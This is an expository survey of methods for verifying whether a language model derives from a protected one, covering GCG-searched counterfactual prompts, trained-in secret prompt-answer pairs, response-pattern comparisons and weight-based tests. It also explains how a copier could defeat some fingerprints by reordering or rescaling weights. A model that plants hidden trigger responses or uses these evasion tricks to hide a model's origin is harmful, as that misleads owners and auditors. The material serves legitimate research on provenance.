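*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to avoid having to judge free text. Its method, TCF, takes questions from MMLU, a public test, and tells the model to reply with one capital letter from A to D. A simple program reads the letter and counts any unclear reply as a miss. The first threshold then needs no judgement, because the program only checks whether the reply matches the recorded letter.

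As with DuFFin's questions, unrelated models may agree on the correct letter. TCF therefore records a letter that the protected model would normally avoid, and changes the prompt until the model switches to this "counterfactual" answer.

The owner first asks the protected model the plain question and estimates the probability of each letter. The least likely letter becomes the target, but if even that letter is too likely, the owner drops the question. The owner then runs a GCG search of up to 200 rounds to find a 20-token prefix that makes the target likely. The owner can send the resulting prompt to the protected model several times and keep it only if at least, say, 80% of the replies give the target. The finished key has 20 prompts, five each from chemistry, engineering, health and physics.

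The source-model counterfactual margin decides whether a prompt is good enough. It uses log-odds, L = ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability that the protected model gives the target letter. L is 0 when q is one half, positive above that and negative below it. The margin is

Γ = min { L(after), −L(before) }

where "before" refers to the plain question and "after" to the changed prompt. Taking the smaller value means that a prompt can't make up for a weak result on one side with a strong result on the other.

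Suppose the protected model answers a plain question with B 80% of the time, A 10%, C 7% and D 3%. D, the least likely answer, becomes the target, and −L(before) = ln(0.97 / 0.03) ≈ 3.48. If the search raises D to 90%, L(after) = ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20. The margin is the smaller of the two values, 2.20. The prompt passes if the required margin is 2, which means D must be at most 11.9% before the search and at least 88.1% after it. If the search had stopped at 80%, the margin would have been 1.39 and the prompt would have failed. Raising D to 99% would increase L(after) to 4.60, but the margin would be only 3.48 because D starts at 3% on the plain question.

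It might seem sensible to make the margin as large as possible. Wu and colleagues give bounds that appear to support this:

P(derived model gives target) ≥ σ(Γ − ε_D)

P(independent model gives target) ≤ σ(ε_I − Γ)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts log-odds to a probability. ε_D is the most that fine-tuning or another change weakens the effect in a derived model. ε_I is the most that the changed prompt lifts the target in an independent model, measured from the protected model's log-odds on the plain question. A larger Γ would improve both bounds if ε_D and ε_I stayed fixed, but ε_I grows when the prefix is very strong, because the prefix starts to push unrelated models towards the target letter too. In the experiments, the gap between derived and independent models was widest at a fairly high margin and narrowed again at the highest ones. A strict margin also rules out more questions.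 The search therefore stops at the first prefix that passes.

The bounds promise less than the results deliver. Values of 2.97 for ε_D and 3.98 for ε_I covered 90% of the cases that Wu and colleagues measured. The derived model's lower bound exceeds the independent model's upper bound only if 2Γ is greater than the sum of the two, so Γ has to be above about 3.48. That means moving the target from under 3% to over 97%. At the margin of 2.20 in the example, the bounds guarantee only that a derived model gives the target at least 32% of the time and an independent one at most 86%, which tells the owner nothing useful. The case for TCF rests on its test results:

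| Protected model | TCF | TRAP | ProFLingo | ZeroPrint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.972 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.824 | 0.789 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.825 | 0.891 |
| Average AUC | 0.986 | 0.793 | 0.888 | 0.913 |

ZeroPrint is an untargeted method that *Reading Between the Lines* introduced. The test covered 50 derivatives in all, with 8 to 11 independent models for each protected one. The average share of target letters that each group gave shows how much room there was between them:

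| Protected model | Its own score | Derived models | Independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The AUC can be perfect even when the gap between derivatives and independent models is narrow. Among the models listed for Qwen3-1.7B Base, the weakest derivatives gave 8 of the 20 target letters and the closest independent models gave 7. Prompts with a margin of 2 should draw the target letter from the protected model at least 88% of the time, or on about 18 of 20 prompts, but the protected Mistral model gave it on only 12. Some prompts evidently worked less well during verification than during the search.

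Llama3-8B was the only protected model for which TCF made ranking errors. An Italian fine-tune of it gave 6 of the target letters, while Llemma, Tulu 2 and one of the Vicuna models gave 7 each. All three count as independent here, but they derive from earlier generations of Llama. With so few prompts this could be chance, though it resembles the trouble ProFLingo had with Mistral's sibling.

Wu and colleagues also tried distillation, training a Llama-2-7B student on 2,472 of Mistral's answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions, without the special prefixes. The student's AUC under TCF rose from 0.31 before training to 0.88 afterwards, which is consistent with it outscoring seven of eight independent models. Flagging this student would be a false positive by the inheritance standard.

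### Training the pairs in before release

An early example of a trained-in fingerprint is *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), which used a short round of fine-tuning to plant secret prompts and an answer in 11 models. According to *CTCC* (2025), one variant freezes the main network and trains only a small added module and the layer that turns tokens into numbers. Putting the secret phrase in a chat-like format made the model more likely to give the planted answer. In the version that *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested, eight random strings all lead to the same random answer. A single match is enough for a verdict (a ζ of 1/8) because an unrelated model is very unlikely to produce that exact string.

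*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) scales this up to 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. Planting that many bizarre answers would probably damage the model, so the method uses ordinary questions with sensible but uncommon answers. It skips the model's most likely next tokens and picks from the few ranked just below them. Asked for the official language of Germany, for example, the model might learn to say "Deutsch". An answer that already has some probability takes less training to plant. The verdict is "derived" if more than m of the M pairs tested match, which is the ζ rule stated as a count. The paper reports that the model kept its general ability and that the pairs survived ordinary fine-tuning.

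The method may not work equally well on every model. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted such pairs in three models. Before any further changes to the models, the success rate was 88% on Llama3-8B and 89% on Llama3.2-3B, but only 10% on Qwen3-8B.

Yamabe and colleagues designed MergePrint for owners who fear that someone will merge their model with others. They assume that the protected model is itself a fine-tuned version of a public base model, and they train the pair into a simulated merge:

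simulated weights = base + α · (owner's model − base)

Training uses an α of 0.1. If fine-tuning moved a weight by 0.5, the simulated merge moves it by only 0.05, and the planted answer must still appear. Before training, a GCG search adjusts the prompt so that the model already tends to give the chosen answer, with a penalty if the base model gives it too. Training then took only 18 steps, and the whole process took under 10 minutes. In a three-way merge that gave the fingerprinted model a weight of 10%, the answer still appeared in at least 93% of samples. Across ten benchmark tasks, WizardMath's scores changed by an average of 0.15 points, compared with 0.92 for Instructional Fingerprinting. Yamabe and colleagues don't expect the pair to survive distillation, because ordinary prompts never produce the answer for a student model to learn.

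MergePrint measures its success rate by sending one prompt many times. Thirty correct replies to the same prompt show that the effect is stable, but they are much weaker evidence of descent than correct replies to thirty different prompts.

*KINGUARD* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) marks a model by continuing its pretraining on more than 300 short texts, written for the purpose, about six invented people in two families. To test a suspect, the owner gives it the first half of a text and measures how many word sequences in its continuation overlap with the real second half. The owner then compares the overlap scores for these private texts with those for control texts, without applying a threshold θ to individual texts, and reports an AUC, which measures how well the model's scores separate the two kinds of text. The paper calls this number a "success rate", but an unmarked Llama 2 model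 gets 55%, so the 69% that the marked model kept after one round of fine-tuning is far less impressive than a 69% match rate would be.

The newest of these schemes, SimPrint, encodes a message in the model's answers. Hong and colleagues wrote 192 natural questions with two acceptable answers each, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. For about half of the questions, the model's usual answer already gives the required bit, so only the other half need editing. The 192 bits (24 bytes) encode an eight-character name with enough redundancy to recover it if up to eight bytes are wrong. Hong and colleagues recovered the full name after every modification they tried.

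That redundancy tolerates less error than it seems to, because each byte depends on eight answers and a single wrong one spoils it. In one experiment, the model gave 90.6% of the expected answers and the check still failed. If errors are spread at random, the chance that a byte is correct is 0.906^8, or about 0.45, so roughly 13 of the 24 bytes would be wrong. By the same reasoning, SimPrint needs about 95% of the answers to be right, whereas TCF can separate most models at 40%.

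SimPrint also seems to reduce model quality slightly. Hong and colleagues attribute the changes in benchmark accuracy to noise, since the averages fell by no more than 0.02. But of the 27 individual scores they list, 20 fell, six stayed the same and only one rose.

### Which kind of key to use

Fragile prompts are an advantage for checking that a service runs one exact model. Wu and colleagues queried Llama-3-8B-Instruct through a commercial API, and TRAP scored 0.45 for the real model and 0 for three unrelated ones. TCF scored 0.29 for the real model and up to 0.12 for the others. TRAP was clearly ahead here, although it had done worst on derivatives. An owner looking for derivatives needs prompts that keep working when the weights change, and must accept that closely related models may also give the expected answers.

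Odd-looking prompts are easy for an operator to spot. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and Xu, Tian and colleagues measured about 15 for KinGuard's stories, 1,048 for the Instructional Fingerprinting prompts and 11,249 for ProFLingo's. Wu and colleagues tried to disguise TCF's prefixes by scattering the fragments through the question, introduced by phrases such as "note this clue:". This lowered the perplexity and kept the AUC high, but a question about minerals that contains the clue "Before-control" would still puzzle a human reader. With fully natural pairs, an unrelated model might well output the expected answer, such as "Deutsch", so the owner needs more pairs for a match to be strong evidence.

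| Scheme | How the owner gets the pairs | Different prompts per test | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | search | 50 | about 10% |
| TCF | search | 20 | a share fixed in advance |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | training | 8 | 1 |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | training | up to 24,576 | more than m of M |
| SimPrint | training | 192 | enough to decode the name |

Searching for prompts mainly takes computing time. TCF needed about 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 1.7 billion weights, or nearly seven hours for the full key, and its accuracy improved quickly from 5 to 10 prompts and then levelled off. ProFLingo's original search took about an hour and a half per prompt, or 75 hours for 50. Trained-in pairs are easier to produce in bulk, and an owner with thousands can reveal some as evidence and keep the rest secret. But a service may limit how many queries the owner can send,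 so a large key is partly a reserve for later tests.

The release date often determines whether an owner can train prompt-answer pairs into a model or must search for prompts. Because Kimi K2.5 was already public, Moonshot AI would have had to search. The search would have required computing gradients through a model about 130 times the size of the largest protected model in the TCF experiments, which has 8 billion weights. Training pairs in before release would have avoided the search, but the pairs might not have survived training as heavy as Cursor's.

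## Comparing patterns in a model's responses

An untargeted fingerprint has no expected answers, so the owner doesn't need to search for unusual prompts. *FLIPS* (2026) distinguishes targeted from untargeted fingerprints by whether a single set of prompts suits one particular model or can tell many models apart.

In exchange, the owner gets weaker evidence, because unrelated models often answer ordinary questions alike. An untargeted extractor has to find response patterns that come with the weights. How well it can do this depends largely on whether the service returns logits, a few probabilities or only text.

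### The space of a model's logits

A tester who can get a model's logits can check them against the protected model's final layer. That layer computes logits as W·h + b, where h is the list of activations it receives. Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, leave out b and rely on h being much shorter than the list of logits. In Gemma, the Google model they tested, h has 2,048 activations and the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, each with its own logit. For any prompt, the logits are a weighted sum of the 2,048 columns of W, and such sums make up a tiny part of all possible lists of 256,000 numbers.

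Suppose a model has only two activations and three tokens, and the columns of W are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The third logit then always equals the sum of the first two, so every output lies on one plane. A suspect model that returns (2, 1, 3) could have the same final layer, but one that returns (2, 1, 0) could not, because that point is 1.73 away from the plane.

Yang and Wu calculate this distance as

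d = ‖s − W·x‖

where s is the suspect's logits and x is whichever set of activations brings W·x closest to s. Ordinary Euclidean distance fits here because an output either lies in the space or doesn't, and a copy's outputs should be at zero apart from rounding errors.

The distance stops working once fine-tuning changes the final layer. Yang and Wu fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and adds a low-rank matrix. Because this matrix can change the outputs in only a few independent directions, they also counted how many dimensions must be added to the protected model's output space before it contains 300 of the suspect model's outputs.

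| Suspect | Average distance | Extra dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 0.00008 | 1 |
| Gemma, LoRA on the attention layers | about 0.0001 | 1 |
| Gemma, LoRA on the final layer | 670,000 to 760,000 | 11 to 22 |
| Gemma-2 | 550,000 | 300 |

By distance alone, Gemma with a fine-tuned final layer looks less related to Gemma than Gemma-2 does. Counting extra dimensions correctly ranks the fine-tuned model as closer. Gemma itself has one extra dimension, which comes from converting probabilities back to logits. The printed procedure counts every output that falls outside the original space, which would probably give about 300 for the fine-tuned final layer too. The reported counts of 11 to 22 make sense only if the tester adds each such output to the space before checking the next one.

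Shared style or training data should hardly affect this test, since two models can write identical text with quite different final layers. But the evidence for this is weak, because Gemma-2 was the only comparison model, and Yang and Wu say it could be a new model or a very heavily fine-tuned Gemma. They also tested only LoRA fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning could change the final layer in every direction and make a derived model look independent.

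Getting the logits can take many queries. If a service returns the five highest probabilities and lets users raise chosen logits, the tester can push four new tokens at a time into the top five and compare them with a reference token. At that rate, one full output from Gemma takes 64,000 queries and 300 outputs take 19 million. The tester could avoid most of these queries by recovering only, say, 3,000 logits per output, which is more than the 2,048 dimensions. Each output would still take 750 queries.

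Zeng and colleagues need much less information, only the probabilities of the letters A to D. They change each of 971 questions in 13 small ways, such as adding a space or replacing "Choose" with "Select". For each change and letter, they take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, which gives 52 numbers per question. For each pair of models, they keep the 25 questions where the changes shift both models' probabilities most, then calculate the cosine similarity between the two models' numbers for those questions.

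Cosine similarity suits this fingerprint because it compares only the direction of a model's reactions, not their strength. Using it, Zeng and colleagues ranked the documented parent first for all 22 suspects, but for only 14 when they compared the size of the reactions. The method takes 13,594 queries per model. One reordering of the answer options reduced the number of correctly identified parents to 18, and all the mistakes involved Qwen models, which had the most close relatives in the test.

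### Favourite numbers and colours

If a service returns no probabilities, the tester has to rely on repeated samples. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) keeps these cheap by asking for one-word answers. Language models are poor at choosing random numbers. When asked for one between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner used ten requests of this kind, including ones for letters, animals, cities and coin flips, in each of four languages. The fingerprint is the set of 40 answer distributions, each based on 30 samples, or 15 for expensive models.

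A common way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p·log₂(p / q)

It becomes infinite if P includes an answer that never appears in Q, which happens often with 30 samples. Bruckner therefore uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)

Suppose model A always answers 42, and model B answers 42 half the time and 47 half the time. M then gives 42 a probability of 0.75 and 47 a probability of 0.25. KL(A‖M) is log₂(1 / 0.75) ≈ 0.415, and KL(B‖M) is 0.5·log₂(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5·log₂(0.5 / 0.25) ≈ 0.208. Their average is about 0.31. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no answer in common score 1.

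In July 2026, Bruckner applied the method to 165 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and split each model's samples into two halves. The median distance was 0.140 between halves of the same model and 0.463 between different models. With all 40 probes, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold it rejected true matches and accepted false ones at the same rate. At that threshold, it rejected about 12 of 165 true matches and accepted nearly 2,000 of 27,060 false ones. The equal error rate was 10.6% with eight probes and 23.3% with one.

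These figures are for checking whether two sets of answers come from the same model. None of the true matches involved a fine-tuned copy, so an owner can't assume the test would detect derivatives with the same error rate. Bruckner's test of lineage gave weaker results. The closest other model belonged to the same documented family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

The comparison did not always match a derived model to its base model's family. Cogito v2.1, which Deep Cogito trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, was closest to three DeepSeek models, but Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B, a derivative of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training can overwrite the response patterns a model gets from its base. Unrelated models may also pick the same numbers most often because they were trained on the same web pages, or because one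 was trained on the other's answers.

Two providers' versions of the same model also differed, with a median distance of 0.227. In 10 of 34 such pairs, the two versions were farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner mentions updated weights and quantization as possible harmless causes of such differences.

The method costs little. Eight probes with 15 samples each take 120 queries, and Bruckner spent about $0.21 per model on the full set. However, it requires a direct answer, so Bruckner excluded models that always reason before replying. An owner who suspects such a model would need a different test.

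### Learning a model's style from its text

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) designed *LLMmap* for security testers who want to know which model runs inside an application. It needs only eight queries, including "Who created you?", a harmful request that most models refuse, and questions that mix languages. A text encoder turns each query and response into vectors, and a small network combines the eight pairs into one fingerprint.

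Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on responses from models running under many system prompts and sampling settings. Contrastive training made fingerprint vectors from the same model point in similar directions even when the settings differed, so they used cosine similarity to compare a new application's fingerprint with those in a database. This method identified the right model 91% of the time among 42 known versions, and 81% of the time for versions left out of the training. A separate classifier, which could only choose among the 42 versions, reached 95.3%.

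LLMmap is a poor fit for ownership disputes because of its training pairs. Its network is trained to separate any two versions of a model, while DuFFin's encoder is trained to place a fine-tuned copy near its parent. One of LLMmap's main errors was confusing Llama-3-70B-Instruct with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. Pasquini and colleagues count that as a mistake, but Meta, as the owner of Llama, would want the two to match.

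LLMmap's queries can also reveal traces of a model's training data. Pasquini and colleagues got responses from openchat_3.5 that named it as ChatGPT, and from Phi-3-mini that named it as GPT-4. They attribute most such false answers to training on other models' outputs, usually OpenAI's. A fingerprint that relies on "Who created you?" could therefore place a model near ChatGPT even if it has none of ChatGPT's weights.

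Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare models without training an extractor. They encode a model's responses to 600 prompts from six public datasets as vectors, join these end to end, and shorten the result by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves Euclidean distances, so they compare models by the Euclidean distance between their shortened vectors. They computed these vectors for 305 models and can add a new model without recalculating the others. However, the encoder captures what a response means, so unrelated models that give the same correct answers will tend to have similar vectors.

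### CoTSRF and its reversed rule

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CoTSRF*, look at how a model reasons rather than what it concludes. They send it 50 or 100 reasoning questions with an instruction to devise a plan and solve the problem step by step. They then train an encoder on triplets of responses, two from the protected model and one from another model, with the loss

max(0, ‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 5)

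Here a and p are the vectors for the protected model's two responses, and n is the vector for the other model's response. The loss is zero when n is at least 5 units farther from a than p is.

For each question, the tester measures the distance between two of the protected model's responses, then the distance between a third response from the protected model and the suspect's response. If the suspect is a copy, both sets of distances should have the same distribution. The tester measures the difference between the distributions with KL divergence, which allows for the protected model's variation from one response to the next. Ren and colleagues smooth the distributions first and replace very small probabilities with 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the divergence finite.

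The paper says to call the suspect "infringing" if the divergence is at or above the threshold, but the results require the opposite:

| Protected model | Divergence for copies | Divergence for other models | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 0.8 to 1.5 | 299 to 304 | 8 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 5.9 to 8.9 | 401 to 426 | 85 |
| Vicuna-7b | 1.1 to 1.7 | 151 to 154 | 18 |

The inequality in the printed rule is almost certainly a misprint. As written, it would have the tester clear the copies and accuse the other models. Ren and colleagues report true positive rates of at least 98.8% here and no false positives, so they must have flagged low values.

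The text also swaps the thresholds for Guanaco and Vicuna, and the table's values are more plausible. With Guanaco as the protected model and 50 questions, the unrelated model InternLM had an average divergence of 19.4 and a false positive rate of 3%. The text's threshold of 18 would probably have produced many more false positives.

The numbers are also oddly large. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, the KL divergence between distributions that each add up to 1 can't exceed about 23. Ren and colleagues apparently added up unscaled densities at 1,000 points, so a tester who used a different number of points would need new thresholds.

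CoTSRF's training also treats Vicuna v1.3 and Guanaco as unrelated when either one is the protected model, although both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's original LLaMA. The encoder may therefore learn to recognise one version rather than shared ancestry. However, CoTSRF still detected every copy of Llama-2 after LoRA fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues concede that two models with the same architecture and training data could become nearly indistinguishable, though they consider this very rare.

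### Changing the prompt and watching the response

Two unrelated models may give similar answers to one prompt but react differently when its wording changes. ZeroPrint, the method from *Reading Between the Lines*, uses these reactions as the fingerprint. It starts with two pieces of code for the model to complete and makes four variants of each by replacing words with similar ones. The tester sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, 200 queries in total, and averages the encoded responses to reduce random variation.

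For every variant, ZeroPrint compares the change in the prompt's vector, Δx, with the change in the average response's vector, Δy. It looks for a matrix J that predicts one from the other by minimising

Σ ‖Δy − J·Δx‖² + α‖J‖²

J estimates the Jacobian, which describes how small changes in the input affect the output. The second term keeps the entries of J small. The fingerprint is the average of J over the two original prompts, and the score is the Pearson correlation between two models' matrices. Pearson correlation compares the pattern of the entries and is unaffected by their overall size and average, so a model whose output changes more with every input change can still match its parent.

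The paper justifies this with a calculation for a single artificial neuron, in which the gradient carries more information about the weight than the output does. A language model that returns sampled text is very different from a single neuron. The estimate is also very rough, because ZeroPrint fits the 768 × 768 (about 590,000) entries of each J to only four variants. Using 14 variants per prompt raised the AUC on Shao and colleagues' benchmark from 0.720 to 0.778 but tripled the number of queries to 600.

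Both models receive the same prompts, so any difference between their matrices has to come from Δy. SetPrint, the method from Han and colleagues, leaves out the matrix and compares the response changes directly:

1. Take four programming prompts, each cut to its first 20 words, and make four variants of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words.
2. Send all 20 prompts to both models ten times, which again takes 200 queries per model, and average the encoded responses to each prompt.
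3. Subtract the average response to the original prompt from the average response to each variant, and scale the result to length 1. This gives 16 changes per model.
4. Subtract the mean of a model's 16 changes from each of them, then average the dot products of matching changes from the two models.

In symbols,

score = (1/16) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)·(r′ᵢ − r̄′)

where rᵢ is the protected model's change for variant i, r′ᵢ is the suspect's, and r̄ and r̄′ are the means. The dot product fits because each change has an exact counterpart in the other model. Scaling prevents a few large changes from dominating the score.

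Subtracting the mean removes the change that all typos cause in a model's response. Suppose two typos change the protected model's response by (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A copy changes in the same way, while an unrelated model has the two changes swapped. The average cosine similarity to the protected model is 1 for the copy and 0.6 for the unrelated model, because all the changes point in roughly the same direction. After subtracting the mean, (0.8, 0.4), the average dot products are 0.2 for the copy and −0.2 for the unrelated model.

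Han and colleagues tested SetPrint on the same benchmark, called LeaFBench, with 13 protected models:

| Method | AUC | Derived models detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| SetPrint | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| SetPrint without subtracting the mean | 0.755 | 33.3% |
| SetPrint, changes shuffled within each prompt | 0.746 | 33.5% |
| SetPrint, all changes shuffled | 0.494 | 5.0% |
| ZeroPrint, rerun by Han and colleagues | 0.721 | 32.0% |

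The partial AUC, which covers only false positive rates up to 5%, was 0.704 for SetPrint and 0.667 for ZeroPrint. Among the compared black-box methods that need no labelled training examples, SetPrint performed best, but it still missed three in five derived models at a false positive rate of 1%.

Shuffling the typos within each prompt lowered the AUC by only 0.03, while shuffling them across prompts removed the signal completely. This suggests that SetPrint relies mostly on how a model reacts when a particular prompt is damaged, and much less on the particular typo. Two models that learned from the same code might react similarly to the same damaged programming prompt, and subtracting the mean would not remove that similarity. Han and colleagues did not test independent models with matched training data, so we don't know how often this would cause a false match.

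Text-only methods were less accurate when Zeng and colleagues used them to identify a suspect model's parent. ZeroPrint ranked the documented parent first for 7 of the 22 suspects, and LLMmap did so for 5. Model Equality Testing, which statistically compares two models' repeated responses, did so for 14.

Differences in prompt format can also hide a relationship between models. Zhang and colleagues tested base models with plain text but used chat templates for the suspect models designed for them. In that setting, ZeroPrint's AUC was 0.535 and LLMmap's was 0.480, both close to random guessing. When the protected models were instruction-tuned and also used chat templates, the scores rose to 0.775 and 0.851. An owner comparing a base model with a chat service would do better to use an instruction-tuned version of the base model, if one exists, and prompt it in the same chat format.

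## Comparing weights and activations

A tester who can download the suspect model avoids most of the interference that affects black-box tests, because system prompts, sampling settings and chat templates don't change the weights in the file. Shao and colleagues sort white-box extractors by whether they use the weights, the activations a model computes from a text, or the gradients. Shao and colleagues know of only one gradient-based extractor for language models, TensorGuard, which adds random noise inside the model and records how the gradients respond.

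Comparing weights needs no secret key, but comparing activations requires texts to feed into both models. Researchers often use public texts, but a copier might train the model to produce different activations on them. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the tester keeps the texts private, even though the tester can see inside the suspect model.

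The main difficulty in comparing weights is that a copier can rearrange them before publishing the model, without changing any output. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Attention uses four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O). In a simple feed-forward part, a matrix W₁ produces thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units, and W₂ combines them into the output. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so a copier can shuffle them by reordering the rows or columns of W₁ and W₂ to match, and the output stays the same.

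### Products that survive reordering

The simplest method is to join all of a model's weights into one vector and take its cosine similarity with another model's vector. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-7B with ten models fine-tuned from it and four models of the same size trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models all scored above 0.995 and the others below 0.016. Fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights only slightly, while the weight vectors of two separately trained models, with billions of entries each, are almost perpendicular.

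Further training to push the weights away from the original damaged the model. LLaMA-7B fine-tuned with a penalty on similarity to the original weights averaged only 40.3 on eight benchmarks at a similarity of 0.97, compared with 62.5 for the same fine-tuning without the penalty. But a copier can get a much lower similarity without damaging the model by reordering hidden units.

A copier can reorder a network's hidden units, which changes its weight vector but not its outputs. Suppose a feed-forward network has one input and two hidden units, and each unit outputs zero if its value is negative. The input weights are 3 and −1, and the output weights are 2 and −4. An input of 1 gives 3 × 2 = 6, and an input of −1 gives 1 × −4 = −4. If the copier swaps the units, the input weights become −1 and 3, the output weights become −4 and 2, and the network still returns 6 and −4. But the weight vectors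 before and after the swap, (3, −1, 2, −4) and (−1, 3, −4, 2), have a cosine similarity of −0.73.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues describe two more such changes. A copier can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in W_K, or do the same with W_V and W_O. The copier can also reorder the entries of the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, as long as every layer follows the new order. HuRef compares three products in which all these changes cancel:

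M_a = X·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Xᵀ

M_b = X·W_V·W_O·Xᵀ

M_f = X·W₁·W₂·Xᵀ

Here X holds the embeddings of selected tokens, and the superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. If W_Q and W_K were the single numbers 6 and 2, a copier could change them to 18 and 2/3 without changing their product, 12. Multiplying by X on both sides cancels any reordering of the embeddings, because X is reordered in the same way.

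To choose the tokens, the tester splits a large collection of text into tokens, drops any token that never appears, and keeps the 4,096 rarest of the rest, because further training changes the embeddings of rare tokens least. Dropping absent tokens also helps when a copier has added new ones to the vocabulary, for example to teach the model Chinese. The products are 4,096 × 4,096 matrices whatever the size of the model, so the tester can compare them by cosine similarity. Derived models scored at least 0.91, and independent ones scored at most 0.03.

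Zeng, Zhou and colleagues wrote that their list covers every rearrangement that preserves a model's design and output, but Zhu and colleagues later found others that evade HuRef.

HuRef also converts the products into a picture of a dog, so that an owner can publish a fingerprint without publishing the weights. Models with the same base should produce similar dogs. According to Xu and colleagues, HuRef now verifies these fingerprints with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let an outsider check that a fingerprint came from the owner's weights without seeing the weights.

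### Patterns from layer to layer

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, reduce each attention matrix to one number, the standard deviation of its entries. A model with 32 layers then has four sequences of 32 numbers, one each for queries, keys, values and output. For each type of matrix M, the score is the correlation between the two models' sequences:

σ_l = std(M_l)

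ρ = corr(σ of model A, σ of model B)

If one model has fewer layers, the tester stretches its sequence by linear interpolation to match the length of the other's. Yoon and colleagues also rescale each sequence to mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the curves easier to compare on a chart but does not affect the correlation.

The method favours attention matrices because a copier can easily change the small normalisation vectors, and may rework the feed-forward weights when turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. The method became known through a dispute over Huawei's mixture-of-experts model, Pangu Pro MoE.

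Reordering a matrix does not change the standard deviation of its entries, so the method still works after permutation. Yoon and colleagues also call it robust to linear projection, but a copier could defeat it by rescaling each layer differently. Suppose the standard deviations of W_Q in three layers are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The copier multiplies W_Q by 3 in the first layer and divides it by 3 in the last, then makes the opposite changes to W_K. The sequence is now 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and its correlation with the original is −1, but the output of a standard attention layer does not change.

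Unrelated models also have quite similar sequences. Most of the correlations among the 12 models that Yoon and colleagues compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. The interpolation assumes that the values change smoothly from layer to layer, and if they do, 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent observations. An ordinary significance test would then overstate the significance of a high correlation.

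GhostSpec, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Ghost in the Transformer*, uses the same kind of matrix products as HuRef but keeps only their singular values. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are these amounts, listed from largest to smallest. They stay the same if someone reorders or rotates the matrix's inputs and outputs, so GhostSpec does not need token embeddings. For each layer, it calculates the singular values of

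M_qk = W_Q·W_Kᵀ and M_vo = W_V·W_O

The copier's rescaling from the earlier example would cancel in M_qk. Wang and colleagues expect large singular values to survive fine-tuning because Staats, Thamm and Rosenow found that fine-tuning mainly changes directions with small ones.

To compare two layers, the tester drops the smallest singular values of each, rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1 and takes the mean squared difference. For example, if the remaining values are (10, 6, 2) and (10, 4, 2), they become (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.25, 0). The squared differences are 0, 0.0625 and 0, so the distance is about 0.021. In an early experiment that compared the four attention matrices separately, the average distance from Llama-2-7b was 0.0002 for fine-tuned versions and 0.0183 for unrelated models.

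A copier may also have removed or added layers. GhostSpec therefore matches every layer of the shallower model to a layer of the deeper one, keeping them in order and charging a penalty ρ for each layer it skips:

C(i, j) = D(i, j) + min over k < j of [C(i − 1, k) + (j − k − 1)·ρ]

D(i, j) is the distance between layer i of the shallower model and layer j of the deeper one, and C(i, j) is the lowest total of distances and penalties for matching the layers up to that pair. Suppose someone copies a three-layer model and removes its middle layer. Each remaining layer is 0.001 from its original and 0.02 from every other layer, and the penalty ρ is 0.005. Matching the two layers to layers 1 and 3 gives a total of 0.001 + 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.007, while matching them to layers 1 and 2 gives 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021. The tester picks the match with the lower total and averages its distances, without the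 penalty, to get 0.001. A sigmoid function then converts this average into a similarity between 0 and 1.

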